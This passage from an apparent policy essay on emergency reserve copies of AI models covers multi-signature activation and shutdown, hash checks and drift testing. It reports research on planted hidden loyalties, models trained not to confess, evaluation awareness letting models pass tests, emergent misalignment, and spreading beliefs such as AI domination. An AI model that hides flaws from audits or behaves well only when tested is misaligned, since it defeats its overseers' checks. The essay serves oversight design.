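A drill on spare equipment tests whether people know the procedure and whether the software runs, but not whether the drive at a hidden site still works or the site's generator will start. The controllers could unplug one site's outside lines and test it directly, but that site might be unavailable if an emergency began. In the earlier example of five sites that each had a 50% chance of surviving an attack, taking one out of service would reduce the chance of having a usable copy from 96.9% to 93.8% during the test. Visits for testing could also help a searcher find the site.

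NORAD also changed its line-check messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings. Routine messages to a reserve should likewise have no field that a fault could fill with an activation order. But routine traffic would then no longer show that a real order could get through, so the controllers would have to test the order format separately, perhaps by sending a signed order to the spare server once a year.

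### Activating in stages

In June 1980, bomber crews started their engines but did not take off. Hart and Goldwater defended this as prudent, since bombers under attack would have had only minutes to escape and many more decisions were needed before a nuclear strike. A reserve could also start in steps, each requiring stronger evidence than the last.

| Stage | What the copy can do | Evidence required |
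|---|---|---|
| Power up the server and check the encrypted file | Nothing, because it is not running | One alarm |
| Decrypt and run the copy without any connections | Answer questions on a screen | Two independent signs of an emergency, and five of nine key-holders |
| Let it prepare repairs | Write files that engineers inspect and carry out by hand | Confirmation in person from the places that need help |
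| Connect it to a network | Act directly on other computers | A new order from five holders, limited to named systems |

The calculation about alarms shows why the early steps can rest on weaker evidence. If an alarm has a 9% chance of being real, a step is worth taking when omitting it in a real takeover would do more than about ten times as much harm as taking it in a false alarm. Powering up a server probably meets that condition, unless it would reveal the site, but connecting the copy to a network probably doesn't, because connecting it by mistake could do as much harm as delaying in a real takeover.

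Each stage also adds another chance for a rightful order to fail. If each of the four steps has a 97% chance of going through, the copy reaches the last stage only 89% of the time. A restoration reserve can accept this more easily than a fighting reserve can, because a restoration copy is already useful at the second stage. No step should start the next one automatically. The Pacific command post took off because its preparations continued after everyone knew the alarm was false.

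### Stopping a copy

The controllers also need a way to call off an activation. A stop order needs signatures as strong as those on the start order, or an attacker could forge one and disable the reserve when people need it. Requiring more signatures also makes a false stop order less likely. With nine holders, each of whom has a 5% chance of being compromised, an attacker could issue a false stop order 37% of the time if one signature were enough, 0.8% of the time if three were necessary, and 0.003% of the time if five were.

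Requiring five signatures makes it harder to stop a copy that is doing damage. If each holder has a 20% chance of being unreachable, a legitimate stop order would fail 2.0% of the time, the same as a legitimate start order, but only 0.03% of the time if three signatures were enough. The controllers could let three holders pause a copy for a few hours but require five to shut it down permanently. An attacker who controlled three holders could then delay the reserve's work but not end it. People at the site should also be able to cut the power, since an intruder who reached the switch could do that anyway.

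A stop order helps only if somebody knows it is needed. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on the day it found signs of trouble, but that was about three months after the first incident. And no one can unplug a fighting copy that has spread to other people's computers.

Default shutdown stops a copy after a fixed time unless the controllers renew its permission. This covers cases where nobody notices a problem or nobody can send the order to stop. Like the weak link in a nuclear weapon, it is meant to fail safely. The equipment that enforces the deadline should be outside the copy's control, because a copy that has exceeded its orders might also ignore a deadline.

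The time limit can also stop a copy that was rightly activated. If each renewal has a 99% chance of arriving, a copy that needs one every day has only a 74% chance of running for 30 days without interruption. A copy that needs one every week has a 96% chance, but after a mistaken activation it could run for seven days instead of one. For a restoration reserve, the controllers could reduce this tradeoff by having a missed renewal cut the copy's connections without switching it off. Engineers who had lost touch with the capital could still ask it questions on a screen, and a copy started by mistake could no longer act directly on other computers.

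## Checking that reserve copies still have the right values

A stop order limits the damage a copy with bad values can do, but only after it has started work. The controllers would rather find the problem while the copy is still in its vault. The signs they should look for depend on how the values could have gone wrong, and people use "drift" for several different problems.

A stored file can decay, or somebody can tamper with it. The model may have had a flaw or a secret loyalty before anyone stored it. A running copy may change through further training, memories, long sessions or contact with other copies. A copy can also stay unchanged while the world changes or its controllers change their minds. Strictly, only the change in a running copy is value drift, but any of these problems could make the reserve dangerous or useless, and a check that finds one can miss the rest.

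### Showing that a stored file has not changed

Training cannot change weights on an unplugged drive, so the controllers need to worry only about decay and tampering. They can detect both with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short number, typically 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to alter a file without changing its hash.

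If the controllers record the hash on the day they approve the model, a custodian can recompute it years later and compare. This also works on the encrypted file, so the custodian doesn't need the key. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes existing methods as too slow for companies that want to check very large models at every stage of production. Speed matters less for a reserve, since a monthly check of one drive could run overnight. *Sentry* (2025) computes a hash for each layer of a model as well as one for the whole. Custodians who kept two drives could use separate hashes for the parts of a file to repair a damaged part of one drive from the other.

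A hash can't show that nobody has stolen the model, because copying a file leaves it unchanged. A computer that has been tampered with could also display the expected hash without reading the drive. To guard against a false display, the controllers can prepare a secret list of random numbers before the drive leaves and compute the hash of each number followed by the file. Each month they send the custodian an unused number from the list, and only somebody who has the whole file can return the right hash.

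A copy's behaviour depends on its software, standing instructions and settings as well as its weights, so the hash should cover the whole package. Even then, a model that was disloyal when the controllers stored it will pass every hash check.

### Flaws that were there before storage

Developers can introduce a flaw by accident. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned models (trained finished models further) on coding requests answered with insecure code. Kaplan recounts in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) that one model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when the examples presented it as educational, so the models had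 apparently learned more than a bad coding habit.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the result with OpenAI's GPT-4o and extended it to models trained on bad advice. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and they are harder for a person checking the data to spot. A developer who trained a reserve model for hospital repairs on carelessly chosen examples could therefore damage its values without noticing.

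The severity of the damage is hard to predict. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of unrelated prompts. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary conversation, and only one of six models showed a significant effect, at 18%. Mixing in good data seems to help, though it may make a remaining problem harder to find.

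Kaplan's own experiment shows how a test can miss such damage. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that was subtly harmful. He asked the model 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether it would decline resources or autonomy that its task did not need. He asked them both with step-by-step reasoning on and with it off. The table shows how far the share of acceptable answers fell, compared with a version trained only on correct advice.

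| Harmful share of training data | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | 5 points |
| 50% | 1 point | 15 points |
| 75% | 1 point | 30 points |
| 100% | 12 points | 43 points |

When the harmful share was 75%, a tester who left reasoning on would have found nothing, because the method could reliably detect only falls of about three points or more. Kaplan also read the model's internal state, which had shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. The model's written reasoning showed about as little misbehavior as its answers, so the model does not appear to have been plotting. Reasoning seems to have overridden a harmful inclination that the model still had.

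This matters for a reserve because operators with one server and many hospitals to help might switch reasoning off to save time, and would then be using the copy in a condition nobody had tested. Kaplan used two small models and damaged them on purpose, so his figures may not carry over to larger ones, but testing both settings takes little effort.

### Looking for hidden loyalties

A deliberately planted loyalty is harder to find than accidental damage. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the investigator could only chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best extra tool, which used a helper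 model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

Tools that read a model's internal activity did worse than that, even though they need access that an outside auditor would have to request from the developer. The way the behaviour was planted mattered more. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time when a model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but most of the tool's advantage disappeared when the model had learned from demonstrations and then received the stronger training against confessing. A skilled traitor would presumably choose the method that is harder to detect. However, Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model as the investigator, and a stronger model, or a team of people with months to work, might do better.

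In other experiments, reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who could only question a model missed a planted loyalty unless they knew whom it served, whereas screening the training data revealed suspicious examples. They also describe an exercise by Marks and colleagues in which one group trained models with hidden objectives and others tried to discover them. Asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but examining its internal features could reveal the objective.

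The controllers should therefore demand the training data before they store anything, along with some assurance that it is the real data. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes that the developer sign a single hash covering the starting weights, the data and the training procedure. A checker can then repeat the training and see whether it produces the same model. For a leading model, that would cost about as much as the original training. But the signed hash would be useful even if nobody repeated the training, because the developer could not later give auditors a cleaned-up set of data.

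### Why a passed test can mislead

Evaluation awareness, a model's realisation that it is being tested, may make the model behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI studied a stage of training for OpenAI's o3 model that was meant to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that during this stage the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although nobody had trained it on alignment tests. The figure stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model had not simply begun to mention tests more often in general.

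The 20.6% counts only what the model wrote down. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that a model that doesn't mention being tested may still know it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it studied distinguished tests from real use somewhere in their internal workings. In June 2026 Anthropic reported significant evaluation awareness in a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, some of it unspoken, and said that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

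Awareness of being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo in which suppressing a model's thoughts about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour, while adding such thoughts reduced it. But Kaplan cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did when they didn't say so. o3's rate of misaligned actions was also about the same at the end of the training stage as at the start, even though the model was mentioning tests far more often by then.

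More realistic tests should help. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method that replays records of real use and adds a test at the end. A reserve copy has no everyday users, but the controllers could use records from the public version of the same model. But they can't make the most important tests look ordinary. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that a model may reasonably suspect a test whenever the stakes are unusually high, because nobody normally gives it such tasks.

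A copy could also mistake a real activation for a test and behave well for that reason alone. It might stop behaving well once it had convincing evidence that the disaster was real, perhaps when engineers connected it to a hospital's network. Good behavior early in an activation is therefore weak evidence of how a copy would behave with more access.

### One frozen copy can stand for all

If every stored copy has the same hash, the controllers can test one in a laboratory and apply the results to all of them. They can restart the laboratory copy as often as they like, and it will not remember earlier tests. If it passes 3,000 varied tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than one in 1,000 tests of that kind, since a copy that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The tests would not reveal a loyalty triggered by a phrase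 that none of them included. Any flaw in the laboratory copy is also a common-cause failure, because every copy in the reserve shares it.

Running copies start out identical, but each builds up its own history. Testing the copy in one city provides little evidence about the copy in another if the two have spent six months on different work.

### How running copies change

Models can drift from their instructions over long sessions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, then sent it news and emails favouring the opposite goal. Their drift score compares how the model invested with and without this pressure. If the share of the budget spent on stocks that fit its assigned goal falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

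Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and the instructions stated it plainly. More emphatic instructions greatly reduced them. Arike and colleagues then told the models to pursue profit for a while before returning to their real goal of cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted badly after only 16 rounds of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds, though it sometimes failed to sell the ones it already held. Length alone explained little of the drift. The models seemed to be imitating their own earlier behaviour, although the evidence was only suggestive.

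Those models date from 2024. When Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test in *Inherited Goal Drift* with newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, none drifted noticeably over 30 rounds. But several continued in the wrong direction when they took over a session in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resistant across the main experiments. So if the controllers replace a drifted copy, they should read its notes before giving them to the new one.

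Memories can have a similar effect. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models notes about a user's habits, such as impatience or frugality, and then unrelated professional tasks. The notes made the models choose worse settings for their software tools in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral notes. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent that had built up memories of its earlier work became much less likely to refuse harmful requests, and the share of attacks that worked on it rose from almost none to about a fifth.

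None of these changes would alter the hash of the weights. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) studies how a session's history can keep an agent behaving unsafely even though its weights are fixed. The controllers can also hash a memory file, but if the file is supposed to change every day, they have no correct hash to compare it against, so somebody has to read it.

Copies that communicate can also change one another. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team of six a belief and an urge to spread it, then recorded what the others wrote in their memory files. Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. Three models, including Gemini 3 Flash, adopted the idea that AI should dominate humans, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. In a second experiment, beliefs passed along chains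 of up to ten agents even though the researchers wiped each agent's session after every meeting, because the beliefs survived in files. Restarting a reserve copy is therefore not enough to remove such a belief unless the controllers also erase what the copy has saved.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas made the agents almost immune, but a general reminder may not work as well. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), models playing repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma drifted towards antisocial answers, and repeating their standing instructions often made this worse. The controllers would also have to watch the group as a whole. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) analyses 13,661 wiki edits by AI agents and finds fashions and shared conventions that are invisible in any single agent. Such group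 effects are another reason to let each reserve copy work alone.

### Ten running copies for a year

Suppose a reserve has ten running copies and each has a 1% chance of drifting in any month, independently of the others. Over a year that makes 120 chances, so the probability that at least one copy drifts is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. The 1% is invented, and copies that share memories would not be independent.

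Now suppose the controllers test every copy at the end of each month, replace any that fail, and have an 80% chance of catching a drifted copy each time. They need 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 tests on average to catch one. Since a copy drifts halfway through a month on average, it goes undetected for about three weeks. On a typical day, there is about a 7% chance that at least one of the ten has drifted, which is much lower than it would be without tests.

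This calculation assumes that a copy which passes once by luck may fail next time. But "catches 80%" could also mean that four-fifths of drifted copies always fail and the rest recognise the test and always pass. Repeating the test would not catch that last fifth. Each copy would have a 0.2% chance per month of drifting in a way the test never finds, so the chance that at least one does so would be 21% within a year and 70% within five. The controllers could tell the two situations apart only by using different kinds of test, preferably ones that do not look like tests.

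False alarms add to the difficulty. If each monthly test wrongly fails 2% of sound copies, it will produce about 2.4 false alarms a year, twice the number of copies that drift. Replacing a sound copy does little harm if a fresh one is ready, but it loses whatever the old copy had learned.

It may be better to restart every running copy weekly from its frozen weights with an empty memory. This removes drift caused by sessions and memories, including drift that the copy could hide. It doesn't help if the weights were flawed. It would also hinder a fighting copy, which might need to remember what its opponent did last month. A restoration copy could manage with notes that engineers had written and checked.

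### When the world changes and the copy does not

A frozen copy can become wrong because the world changes after it is stored. Its country may have a new constitution, a former ally may have become an enemy, or the public may have decided that AI should no longer run power stations. The natural check is to start the laboratory copy once a year, brief it on current events and laws, and see whether the controllers would approve its plans today. This catches outdated assumptions only if somebody thinks to ask about them.

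A copy that is told about a change may still not act on it. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes agents that have the latest facts available but still act on an old version. Menon and colleagues tested a change of goal by having models pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewriting the instructions to favour low emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to. A version of the Claude model that reasoned before acting usually switched. A newly started reserve copy should switch more easily, because it has no record of pursuing the old goal.

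Menon and colleagues point out that a model that resists drift by holding firmly to its goals may also be harder to correct. The controllers want a copy that ignores a usurper's emails but accepts a properly signed change of orders. They can allow for both by putting changeable goals in the signed instructions and using training only for lasting ones, such as honesty and obedience to lawful correction.

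### Inspecting, updating and retiring copies

Inspection can endanger the reserve. A visitor might lead an attacker to the site, and a behaviour test requires somebody to decrypt the weights, which gives a thief a chance to steal them in usable form. The controllers can reduce both risks by choosing the least intrusive check that answers their question. The table is inferred from how the checks work.

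| Check | Does it open the site's lock? | Could it reveal the site? | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the encrypted file | No | Only through the custodian's report | Decay or tampering |
| Behaviour tests on a laboratory copy | No | No | Flaws in the shared weights, outdated assumptions |
| Trial start at the site | Yes | Through visitors or power use | Faulty hardware, wrong settings |
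| Tests of a running copy | It is already open | Through visitors or network traffic | Value drift in that copy |

Controllers can answer most questions about the values of dormant copies with hashes and laboratory tests, without opening any of the sites. But they have to reach each running copy to test it. Testing twenty running copies monthly would mean 240 contacts a year, and an attacker might follow or intercept any of them.

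Updates keep the reserve from ageing, but each new version must be checked again, because it has a new hash and a clean audit of the old version doesn't carry over to it. Suppose that 1% of new versions contain a hidden flaw and that audits find 58% of these, the best result in *AuditBench*. The chance that a flawed version gets into the reserve within five years is then about 2% with one update a year and 22% with one a month. A reserve for restoration can use older models and should probably be updated once a year or less, while a fighting reserve would need more frequent updates and so carry more of this risk.

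Sending an update to every site at once would spread any flaw in it to all of them, which is another reason to keep some sites on the previous version. The controllers should also keep an approved old version in the laboratory to compare with new versions. Kaplan argues that comparing two versions is more trustworthy than relying on a single score, because an AI judge's biases largely cancel out if they are the same for both. The comparison won't help if both versions have the same hidden loyalty.

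The controllers can retire a dormant copy without visiting its site. If opening a site takes five of nine key pieces, the copy there becomes unusable once five holders have destroyed theirs, or six if the site has an extra piece in a safe. The controllers have to trust that the holders kept no duplicates, so they should still collect and destroy the drive when they can do so safely. If a running copy's values have drifted, they should cut its connections, save its memory for investigators and start a replacement from the frozen weights.

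The hardest case is a flaw in the frozen weights, because every copy would have it. Retiring them all would leave the country with no reserve until developers had built and checked another model. The controllers could fall back on a second model from a different developer if they had audited it separately.
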